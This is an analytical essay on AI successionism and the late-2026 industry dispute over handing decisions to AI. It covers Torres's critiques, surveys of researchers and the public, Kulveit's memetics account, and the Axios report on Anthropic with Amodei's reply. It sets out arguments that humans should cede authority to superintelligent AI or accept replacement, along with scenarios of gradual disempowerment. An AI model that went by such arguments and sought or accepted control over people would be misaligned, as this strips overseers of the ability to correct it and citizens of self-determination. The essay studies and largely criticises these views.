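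Émile Torres, who criticizes these ideas in several Truthdig essays, calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist". In one of them, *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres starts from Altman's claim that two species who both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Torres reasons that a superintelligence can't become a biological human, so humans would have to become digital to join its side. Torres concludes that Altman's plan for avoiding human extinction would cause it, because digital people would belong to a different species.

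Altman's own words support part of this. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version" of a merge would be uploading our brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. Two years later he joined the waiting list of Nectome, a startup that hoped to preserve brains so that someone could digitise them later. If everyone uploaded themselves, *Homo sapiens* would end, whether or not the people survived the upload.

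But people who merged with AI through brain electrodes would still be biological, as would people who only used chatbots, which Torres fairly dismisses as no real merge. Torres also says that, on Altman's view, AI will enslave those who choose not to merge. Altman's remark was about a future in which nobody merges, where he expected that "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". In "The Merge", he presents fading away as the alternative to a successful merge.

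Altman therefore seems to expect that humanity will have digital descendants. He seems to approve of merging with them but to want to avoid replacement. Torres can fairly argue that a merge would amount to extinction, but the essay's subheading, which says Altman "thinks human extinction is a best-case scenario", is misleading because he presumably believes that an uploaded person survives. Most people may agree with Torres about uploading itself, since 59% of respondents in the AIMS supplement opposed it.

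Torres also worries that the owners of the technology might not let poor people upload themselves, even if Altman sincerely wants everyone to benefit. Altman told The New Yorker in 2026 that winning would mean the "insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us", but he was expressing a hope and did not explain there how the benefits would be shared.

Musk has used the same computing metaphor to make a forecast. In a post that Truthdig quotes, he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". In 2014 he posted that he hoped we were not just the bootloader, and that this was unfortunately becoming more probable, so at that time he regarded the prospect as bad. More recently he has said that almost all intelligence will be digital, with biological intelligence as a "backstop" in case AI proves brittle. Because a backstop has to go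 on existing, he is forecasting something short of full replacement.

Torres thinks Musk's companies are better evidence of his views than his posts are. Musk has said the real battle is between "extinctionists" and "humanists" and counts himself a humanist, but his company Neuralink develops brain implants meant to link people with AI, and xAI is trying to build superintelligence. In an earlier Truthdig essay, Torres concludes that Musk objects only to what might replace us, not to our being replaced. Another explanation is that Musk fears replacement but expects somebody to build superintelligence anyway and would prefer to do it himself.

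In June 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested to the investor Peter Thiel that he would surely prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, then talked about transforming human bodies and minds far more radically than medicine does now.

Thiel's pause is poor evidence of successionism. He may have been wondering whether a radically transformed humanity would still count as the human race. The same ambiguity makes survey questions on extinction hard to word. He did answer in favour of survival, and at most the exchange suggests that he found the question more complicated than most people would.

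### Press reports on the movement

In a 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal, David A. Price called technologists who are at ease with AI replacing us "cheerful apocalyptics". The label would suit Moravec, who used the word "cheerfully" of himself in 1989. Other outlets made the story more sinister. Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism about Price's essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, opens by describing people who are "pretty okay with" humanity's subjugation or replacement. The headline's "secretly hoping" goes further than that, and the best-known members of this group are open about their views.

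Samuel's report for Vox, published on 28 May 2026, is more valuable as evidence because she attended one of the movement's events, Faggella's invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. She could name only the keynote speakers. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence US AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with Carson.

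If Faggella was right about the attendees, Samuel had found dozens of people who reject the idea of AI as only a tool. Some were transhumanists, who hope to improve humans and keep some version of us going, while others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist was excited about merging with AI but thought only a select group would make it through. Not everyone there accepted the name "AI successionist".

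Vox concludes that this is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. The guest list shows that the view interests people in important places. But people go to events out of curiosity or, like Carson, to argue, so attendance can't show how many employees of an AI company agree with Faggella. Faggella's own remark implies that he thinks the view is rare in the country as a whole.

Samuel also connects successionism with effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose prominent supporters include the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan. Verdon has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not favor biological intelligence over machine intelligence. But Tan has denied that e/acc aims to replace humans with robots, and says more technology will mean more humans as well as more AIs. Torres suspects that such denials are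 marketing. That may be true, or Tan may like fast technological progress and have little interest in Verdon's cosmology. We can't assume that everyone who adopts the e/acc label wants humanity to end.

Samuel later discussed her report with Sean Illing on a Vox podcast, where they compared successionism to older religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. The comparison may help explain successionism's appeal, particularly to Verdon, who calls e/acc a "meta-religion", but it doesn't show whether the arguments for successionism are good.

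*The Silent Consensus*, an essay from autumn 2026, is adapted from a lecture its author gave at Harvard. He is affiliated with OpenAI, and he says that people in the technology industry commonly envision a future in which human primacy ends, but mostly leave it unsaid. In his account, this future doesn't require anyone to regard AI as a worthy heir. Companies that let AI systems make their decisions outcompete companies that don't, until human owners and managers have a strong incentive to step aside. This is one man's impression of his industry, and he does not see that future as positive. If he is right, people who merely expect a handover could be far more common in the industry than successionists.

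### Why the view might spread among AI developers

Jan Kulveit, an AI risk researcher, offers a psychological explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He thinks many AI developers know the argument that much more powerful minds might escape our control, yet are helping to build those minds. Since nearly everyone wants to think of themselves as good, this produces cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

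Other feelings add to the tension. Developers may be sad that AI could make human achievements seem pointless, and frightened of extinction. They may also want to be on the winning side of history, and have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better. People are more likely to adopt an idea that relieves this discomfort, whether or not it is true. Successionism lets a developer believe that the future will be good and that building AI is heroic.

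Kulveit thinks people build the view from ideas that are already popular. Misanthropy makes the loss of humanity seem smaller, and the history of civil rights makes a preference for humans look like bigotry. The comparison with children makes AI seem a natural heir. Sutton, for instance, has said that AI will grow up as children do: "We guide them, teach them, but ultimately, they grow into their own beings." Kulveit considers successionism less common among developers than other ways to relieve the tension, such as believing that the risk is low or that it is better for "the good guys" to build powerful AI first.

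Successionists could reply that they simply found the arguments convincing. One reader made this objection in the comments on Kulveit's essay, pointing out that a similar story would discredit almost any belief. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has suggested that people enjoy worrying about AI because it makes them feel they have important secret knowledge. If that doesn't refute warnings about AI, then explaining successionism by dissonance doesn't refute it either. Another reader complained that people who use the language of memetics, the study of how ideas spread, usually want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong.

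Kulveit answered that the arguments themselves are too weak to explain why successionism has spread. He said ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that close to zero philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes. At least one philosopher, Derek Shiller, defends a version of it. He has argued that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free the planet's resources for them. One example does not refute Kulveit's point about philosophers in general, but it shows that a person can reach the conclusion by careful argument, without a career in AI to justify.

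A successionist could also apply this kind of explanation to the opposing view. Verdon has said that evolution gave us a preference for our own group, which extends from family to tribe to nation and finally to "team human". If we should distrust successionism because it arose as a comfort, then we might also have reason to distrust our attachment to humanity because it arose from an evolved bias. Kulveit could respond that people don't need a theory to justify wanting their children to inherit the future, and that if people didn't agree to be replaced, it would mostly have to happen by force or trickery. Sutton insists that the change be voluntary, which would meet this objection only if he allowed people to refuse.

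Kulveit's theory has difficulty explaining Moravec's view. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when superhuman AI seemed remote and few of his colleagues worried that their work might kill everyone. Dissonance about AI risk is therefore unlikely to explain the idea's origin, though it could explain why more developers find it attractive now. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to the development of powerful AI. Researchers could test this by asking developers how dangerous they think their work is and whether they would accept AI as humanity's successor. If those who see little danger were just as likely to accept it, dissonance would be a poor explanation.

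## How AI researchers' views compare with the public's

AI researchers are far more optimistic about AI than the public is, but the best-known surveys of researchers don't show whether they would mind less if AI replaced humanity. Those surveys cover how probable researchers think human extinction is, not whether they think it would be acceptable. The commonly cited estimate that 5% to 10% of AI developers are successionists appears to come from one researcher's memory of his conversations.

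### Critch's estimate

That researcher is Andrew Critch, who has worked on the risks of AI since 2012 and opposes successionism. His recollection reached a wide audience through *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on whether AI could be an acceptable successor. Readers have since repeated the figure as a share of everyone in AI development.

Later in 2024 Critch gave a wider range. He wrote that he had met a surprising number of people who seemed okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He thought "more than 1% of AI developers feel this way", and "maybe as high as 10% based on my personal experience" of talking to hundreds of colleagues.

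Critch did not draw these colleagues at random, and people with unusual views on extinction may be more or less likely than others to discuss it with him. Suppose that a share s of all developers are successionists, and that they are k times as likely as other developers to have such a conversation. Their share of the people he talks to is then

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If the true share of successionists is 3% and they are three times as likely as others to talk to Critch, they will make up 8.5% of his conversations. If they are only a third as likely to talk to him, perhaps because he disapproves of them, they will make up 1%. A true share of 3% could therefore produce almost any figure in Critch's range.

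Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a slightly reworded question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The researchers' median answer had been 5%, while the audience's median before the event began was in the 40% to 60% range. The paper also attributes some of the difference to the new wording, the answer format and the two years of AI progress between the surveys, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are clearly not typical.

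Critch may also overestimate how common this view is, because colleagues who say human extinction would be fine are easier to remember than those who assume it would be terrible. Some people also argue for positions they don't hold in order to test them. Critch asked no fixed question and kept no record of the answers, so nobody can check how many of his colleagues meant what they said.

His later range also includes people who aren't successionists. Some of the motives he describes involve approval of a successor, such as thinking of AI systems as humanity's children. But he also includes people who are angry at humanity over its treatment of the environment, and people who care only about their own goals, whom he compares to tobacco companies. An executive who would risk everyone's death for profit may not think that a world of AI systems would be good.

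It is also unclear how Critch would count someone whose acceptance depends on the circumstances. Alexander writes that he would be "most willing to accept being replaced by AI" if the AI didn't want to replace people by force. He could answer yes or no to a question about extinction by AI, depending on how he imagined it happening.

Coleman and colleagues found that 7% to 9% of their samples of the public called human extinction good, though some of those answers were probably careless and the question was not about AI successors. So even if we took the 5% to 10% at face value, it would not show that AI developers are more comfortable with extinction than other people.

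Critch's recollection suggests that more people in the field hold the view than the few who defend it in public. Journalists disagree about how common it is. David Price's essay in the Wall Street Journal called it "a niche position in the AI world", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, while Vox concluded that it was not a fringe view. Both judgments are impressions, like Critch's. Critch thinks even a small share could matter, because people who tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans would gain power as that economy grew.

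### What the AI Impacts surveys ask

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times, asking mostly the same questions. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 questionnaire as nearly identical to the earlier two. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

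In the survey's most quoted question, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the 2024 round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

The median doubled, but this makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents move from one to the other. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump like this, rose by only about 2 percentage points.

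These answers are forecasts, so a successionist could give any of them. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who answers 20% might be thinking mainly of outcomes where humans survive but lose power, which is closer to handover than to replacement.

The word "disempowerment" also complicates the study of attitudes to succession. If humanity deliberately handed power to a chosen successor, some respondents would call that disempowerment and others an exercise of power. Some people who work on existential risk exclude such a future when they estimate the chance of disempowerment. Successionists are more likely to imagine a deliberate handover, so their answers would depend heavily on how they read the word.

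Another question is about the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divide their probability among five outcomes, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The survey's example of the best outcome is human flourishing that increases quickly, and its example of the worst is human extinction.

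This question involves a value judgement, and AI Impacts made part of it for respondents by giving extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. That leaves no obvious place for a researcher who thinks extinction could be good. Suppose Elena and Farid both expect a 30% chance that AI replaces humanity and a 70% chance that humans flourish alongside it. Elena would hate to see humanity replaced, so she puts 30% on the worst outcome and 70% on the best. Farid thinks a worthy successor would be wonderful. If he answers according to his own values, he puts 100% on the best outcome and looks like an extreme optimist. If he follows the survey's examples, he gives the same answers as Elena and looks as worried as she is. Neither set of answers would identify him as a successionist.

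AI Impacts could look for people like Farid by comparing each researcher's answers to the two questions. A researcher who gives a high probability to extinction or disempowerment but a low one to extremely bad outcomes might be a successionist. But they might instead expect humans to live pleasantly under AI rule, or have had different time periods in mind for the two answers. To distinguish these possibilities, AI Impacts would have to also ask whether a future without humans could be good.

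### Risk estimates and the people who make them

Many researchers are both hopeful and worried. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

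A researcher in this group who supports building such machines is accepting a risk of extinction, which is different from accepting extinction. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 5% chance of death does not think dying would be fine, and may just expect the benefits to be worth the risk. Outsiders could reasonably object that AI researchers are being reckless by taking this risk on everyone's behalf, but that would not make the researchers successionists.

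Some people keep working at AI companies even though they believe the danger from AI is high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high. Asked why he stayed, Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

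These interviews cover a group that the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies have published less in recent years at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on how common successionism is among the people building the most advanced systems. The interviews can't fill it, because Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Successionists at these companies, if there are any, may also be less willing to appear in a series about the dangers of AI.

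Critics have also questioned whether the AI Impacts surveys exaggerate the risks of AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the 2023 survey to effective altruism's interest in existential threats, and reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. If researchers who share this complaint ignored the invitation, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. The survey team checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias less likely on the traits the team could observe, but it can't rule out that researchers who responded had different opinions about AI from those who didn't.

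AI researchers' answers about the distant future also change with the wording of the question. In the 2024 round, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should presumably be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and the survey team is not sure what causes it. Researchers' answers about succession might be just as sensitive to wording as the public's.

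### The same questions for experts and the public

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most useful comparison of the two groups. In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work at AI conferences. Pew weighted the public's answers but not the experts', and the expert results describe only the people who took part.

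| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will harm them personally | 43% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
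| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. The share who expected AI to benefit them personally was 52 percentage points higher among experts. Members of the public were more often unsure, but leaving out unsure respondents only narrows the gap to 48 points.

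Some of the gap may reflect people's circumstances more than their judgement of the technology. AI experts have skills that are in demand, and many earn their living from AI. A customer service worker and a machine learning researcher could agree on everything AI will do and still give opposite answers about whether it will benefit them personally. Personal circumstances matter less for the question about the whole country, where the gap is 39 points.

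The two groups barely differ on trust. More than half of each had little or no confidence in companies, and more than half wanted more control over AI in their own lives. Of these questions, the one about personal control comes closest to addressing human control of AI in general, but it concerns matters such as whether an employer or bank uses AI to assess someone. A person could want that kind of control and still expect AI systems to govern one day, or could accept a bank's use of AI but oppose its use in government.

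In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared the views of 119 academic AI experts and about 1,100 members of the public on 71 short statements about what AI might do, on topics from health care to war. One statement was that AI destroys humanity. Participants rated how likely, risky and useful each statement was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall.

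Across the statements as a whole, the experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt more positive about them. The experts also seemed to give risk less weight relative to benefit. When the researchers modelled how ratings of risk and benefit related to people's overall feelings, risk counted for about half as much as benefit among the public and about a third as much among the experts. An expert and a member of the public who saw the same risks and benefits in a technology would therefore tend to judge it differently.

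The rating of how positive or negative an outcome would be detects successionism better than any question about probability, because it separates what people want from what they expect. But "destroys" describes a violent end, so even someone who would welcome a peaceful succession could give the statement the lowest rating.

Average ratings would also hide a small minority. If 95% of experts rated a peaceful replacement at −90 on a scale from −100 to 100 and 5% rated it at 90, the average would be −81, which looks like near-universal rejection. With 119 experts, 5% is about six people, and the margin of error on that share would be roughly 4 percentage points even if the experts had been a random sample. To compare successionism in the two groups, researchers would need to use larger samples and report the full spread of answers.

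### Optimism, caution and acceptance

The gap in optimism is a poor guide to acceptance of replacement, partly because people can be optimistic about AI for reasons that depend on humans surviving. An expert who expects AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years may be thinking of how better medicine and faster research would help people, and would see replacement as a bad outcome. Pew's time frame also ends long before most peaceful replacements would be complete.

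Pessimism about AI doesn't rule out accepting that it could replace humanity either. Someone who expects AI to take her job and fill the internet with lies might still think that humanity has existed long enough and that a kinder species would deserve to take its place.

We also can't infer researchers' views on succession from how fast they want AI to advance. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Quinnipiac's poll of US adults that September, 77% chose a slowdown or a halt. The questions differed, so the size of the gap means little, but caution is evidently common in both groups.

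A successionist can also favor slowing AI development. Faggella fears that a race would produce an unworthy successor, so he might well choose a slowdown in such a survey. Looking for successionists only among people who oppose a slowdown could therefore miss him.

Pollsters could measure the difference directly by describing a peaceful replacement to AI researchers and the public and asking whether it would be good, acceptable or bad. They should be able to find enough AI researchers, since University College London surveyed more than 4,000 in 2024. In a random sample of that size, an estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, small enough to easily distinguish the two ends of Critch's range.

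Non-response would be a bigger problem. If only 10% of those invited replied, as in the latest AI Impacts round, successionists could be heavily overrepresented because the subject interests them, or heavily underrepresented because they would rather not tell a stranger that they could accept the end of humanity. Anonymous answers would help with this reluctance. To avoid attracting people who are especially interested in succession, the researchers could leave it out of the invitation and ask about it within a general survey about AI.

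## The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about handing power to AI, a topic the surveys of AI researchers do not cover. Axios, a US news site, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Both sides were discussing a future in which humans survive, so the dispute is evidence about attitudes to handing over power rather than to AI replacing humanity.

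### From losing control to giving it away

On 14 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI posted on X that AI progress could go very wrong in two ways, according to La Nación's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI*. Humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could use AI to gain too much power. He called the first outcome "unacceptable" and wrote that OpenAI was "unapologetically on Team Humanity", as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. He proposed keeping safety techniques ahead of what AI systems can do, which suggests he was thinking of people losing control by accident.

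By November Sam Altman was also rejecting the idea that people might give up control on purpose. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето*, a Bulgarian news report, says he told the DealBook Summit, a New York Times business conference, that people were increasingly talking about a gradual handover to AI. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that this was a terrible idea but differed on how to prevent it. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he wanted companies to guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that month that losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" in exchange for curing cancer was "a terrible sales pitch".

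Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, had already called this idea the "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture on 22 October, the basis for his essay *The Silent Consensus*. He told the audience that people in the industry share this consensus because they think the end of human primacy is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. "I despise the silent consensus," he added, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

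Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the dispute on 22 November, just after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The proof has not yet been confirmed. Wang wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving and that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Common Dreams reported that he also questioned the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only choice is how to develop it safely.

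### What Axios reported

The Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), appeared three days later. Mills claimed that it was a "common view" at Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills also claimed that some employees had formed a "consensus" that people will give such systems authority, and often should, if it can be done safely, instead of struggling to stay in control.

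Mills attributed the first claim to unnamed sources and the second to people familiar with internal discussions. She did not say how many sources she had, whether they worked at Anthropic, or how many employees held the view, so the consensus she reported among some employees could involve a dozen people or half the company. Another Axios report, published the day before, drew on more than two dozen sources, but it concerned whether the newest models at Anthropic and OpenAI were safe to release, so it does not corroborate these claims.

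The second claim also combines a forecast with an endorsement. An employee who expects a handover but dreads it would agree with the "will" but not the "should". Ball told Mills that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." He gave no numbers either. The phrase "some decision-making power" is also broad, and could cover anything from setting drug doses to declaring war.

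Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The journalist Garrison Lovely gives a longer version in his newsletter, Obsolete, and attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. In that version, the phrase appears in brackets within a question about the company's vision for a better world in 5, 10 or 15 years, with "(=infinity!?)" after the 15. Kaplan may well have been half joking. It is also unclear who would be in charge, since "in a box" suggests that humans confine the superintelligence, but "ruled by" suggests that it governs them. The slide is weak evidence of what Kaplan wanted then, and weaker still of what Anthropic's employees want now.

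In a New York Times interview in February, Amodei said that people would really want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around, with AI in the role of professor and humans as the graduate students. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using standards derived from human values. But Mills also reports that Amodei expects people to want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

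An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had publicly advocated human control of AI many times, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Neither statement is about what employees believe. The training also doesn't rule out a handover, because an AI that never resisted human oversight could still govern if humans asked it to.

### The case for ceding decisions

According to Mills, "Amodei and others" reason that it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control once AI is demonstrably better than any human at curing diseases, averting disasters or stopping people from hurting themselves. Supporters give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less, if at all, when statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

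The argument can be strong in a field like surgery. Suppose human surgeons lose 2 in every 100 patients during a difficult operation and a robot loses 1. A hospital that performs 10,000 of these operations with human surgeons will lose about 100 more patients than it would with robots. Its managers would struggle to justify those deaths by saying they preferred to keep people in charge. Lovely, who opposes AI rule, also uses robot surgeons to explain its appeal. He writes that if machines outperformed us in every field, letting humans run society might feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship.

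But nearly everyone agrees on what surgery is for, and researchers can count the deaths. If a government had to choose between hip replacements and schools, an AI might predict the effects of each budget better than any minister, but voters would still disagree about which effects they wanted. Proof would also be harder to get. Researchers can compare accidents across millions of car trips, but wars are rare and nobody can rerun one with a different commander. For the largest decisions, an AI might never be able to meet the condition that it be demonstrably better.

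Lovely accepts that it may make sense to hand over control where machines are better at getting what everyone wants. He objects to a small group of technologists making that choice permanently for everyone, when individuals could decide for themselves which decisions to delegate.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on X less than nine hours after the report appeared. In the post, which NDTV Profit printed in full, he wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts that it does, but wrote that even if it did, people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He thinks this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

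On this view, an AI that would save more lives than elected politicians has no more right to rule than a competent king. The king's subjects may be safer, but they did not choose him and cannot dismiss him.

The argument's implications are less clear if people do choose the handover. Suppose a country votes to let an AI set its budget, and can vote to take the power back. The AI's authority would then have democratic approval, as a central bank's does when elected politicians give it the power to set interest rates. Amodei does not discuss this case in his post. His appeal to self-determination is strongest against a handover that nobody could reverse, because today's voters would be choosing for everyone born after them.

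Amodei defended one of his previous remarks, that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to protect democracy, by pointing out that Anthropic had refused to allow its existing models to be used in such weapons. He did not explain what he had meant by turning over "life-critical" cases, or mention the passage about AI systems distributing resources. The news agency AFP, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, was only partly right that he did not address his previous remarks.

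Amodei's denial also covered only his own views, not his employees', so it and the Axios report could both be accurate. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios told Newsweek it stood by its reporting. On 27 November, Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reproduced an Axios article that included both Amodei's denial and a claim from people familiar with discussions at the company. They said the belief that AI will take over decision-making functions from humans was common there. That belief is a forecast, so it is weaker than the original claim that many decisions *should* pass to AI.

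### Losing control by degrees

People could also lose control without deciding to give it up, through the gradual disempowerment that worries Teslo. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball applies a similar idea to the state. Autonomous systems may soon be able to do the fighting, policing and paperwork, and governments may be able to raise revenue from data centres instead of wages. Rulers who no longer depended on soldiers and taxpayers would have less reason to bargain with the public, which could keep its legal rights but have little means of enforcing them. Ball's title comes from James Madison's phrase for limits on power that exist only on paper.

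In comments that Castro quotes, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that within five to 20 years, finance, politics and science may all have become too complicated for any human to understand. Voters could still hold elections, but they could not tell whether the AI's policies were any good, so they would have little basis for keeping or dismissing it.

In a January 2026 contribution to Imagining the Digital Future, a former OpenAI employee connected this kind of gradual loss to replacement, suggesting that people might lose control of the world without noticing and then slowly dwindle in number over a generation. This warning was one of several possibilities the writer raised, but it shows how someone could oppose handing decisions to AI for fear that it would lead to humanity's replacement.

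Ball thinks people who regard the end of human primacy as inevitable have overestimated how quickly it will come. He said at Harvard that if they had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about speed, but slow change so far is limited evidence about what more capable systems will do. Ball acknowledged that he could be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if autonomous companies begin to beat human competitors.

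In The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a student responding to the lecture also criticizes Ball's remedies, saying they would restrict knowledge of AI to a few companies, presumably including OpenAI. If so, the remedies would protect people from rule by AI but risk the other danger Altman described in September, that too few people would hold too much power.

### Automating a task and governing a society

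Amodei complained that Axios had confused two ideas. One is AI governing the world, which he opposes. The other is AI doing particular tasks with less human involvement, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. His view of this second idea is "mixed". He thinks automation will save many lives, but he gave four reasons to limit it:

- AI systems that build their own successors too autonomously may improve faster than people can control or adjust to.
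- Some uses of AI could destroy jobs so quickly that it would make sense to slow or stop them.
- Researchers may not be able to trust an AI's work on alignment.
- People may simply want to go on doing some things themselves, even if AI does them better.

The distinction is clear enough for a car that goes where its passenger asks, but much less clear for an AI that distributes a country's wealth, which could be described as a task or as a large part of governing. One possible test is whether people still set the aim and can take the job back. An AI that designs drugs passes easily if a laboratory chooses the disease and can stop the project. The economy Amodei imagined in 2024 might not pass, because its AI systems would judge what deserved a reward, even if they had learned their standards from humans.

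A society could also fail the test through many small steps. Each company that automated its accounts, hiring or purchasing would hand over one task, but if the whole economy came to depend on those systems, people might no longer be able to switch them off. In Ball's similar argument about soldiers and taxpayers, automating the work of government changes who has power over it, even though nobody transfers government to an AI.

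### Slogans and commercial interests

Amodei accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. He named nobody, and argued that the other companies hold much the same views as Anthropic on automating particular tasks. Constantin (2026) reported on 26 November, in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Elon Musk, who has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", reposted Amodei's statement with the comment "Interesting".

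Wang's post gives the accusation some support. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not commit Meta to slowing down or ask governments to step in. Altman had offered more detail in September, when he said that OpenAI now prepares explicit "safety cases" before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. But a safety case is meant to keep an AI under control during development, and does not limit how many decisions customers will later leave to the AI.

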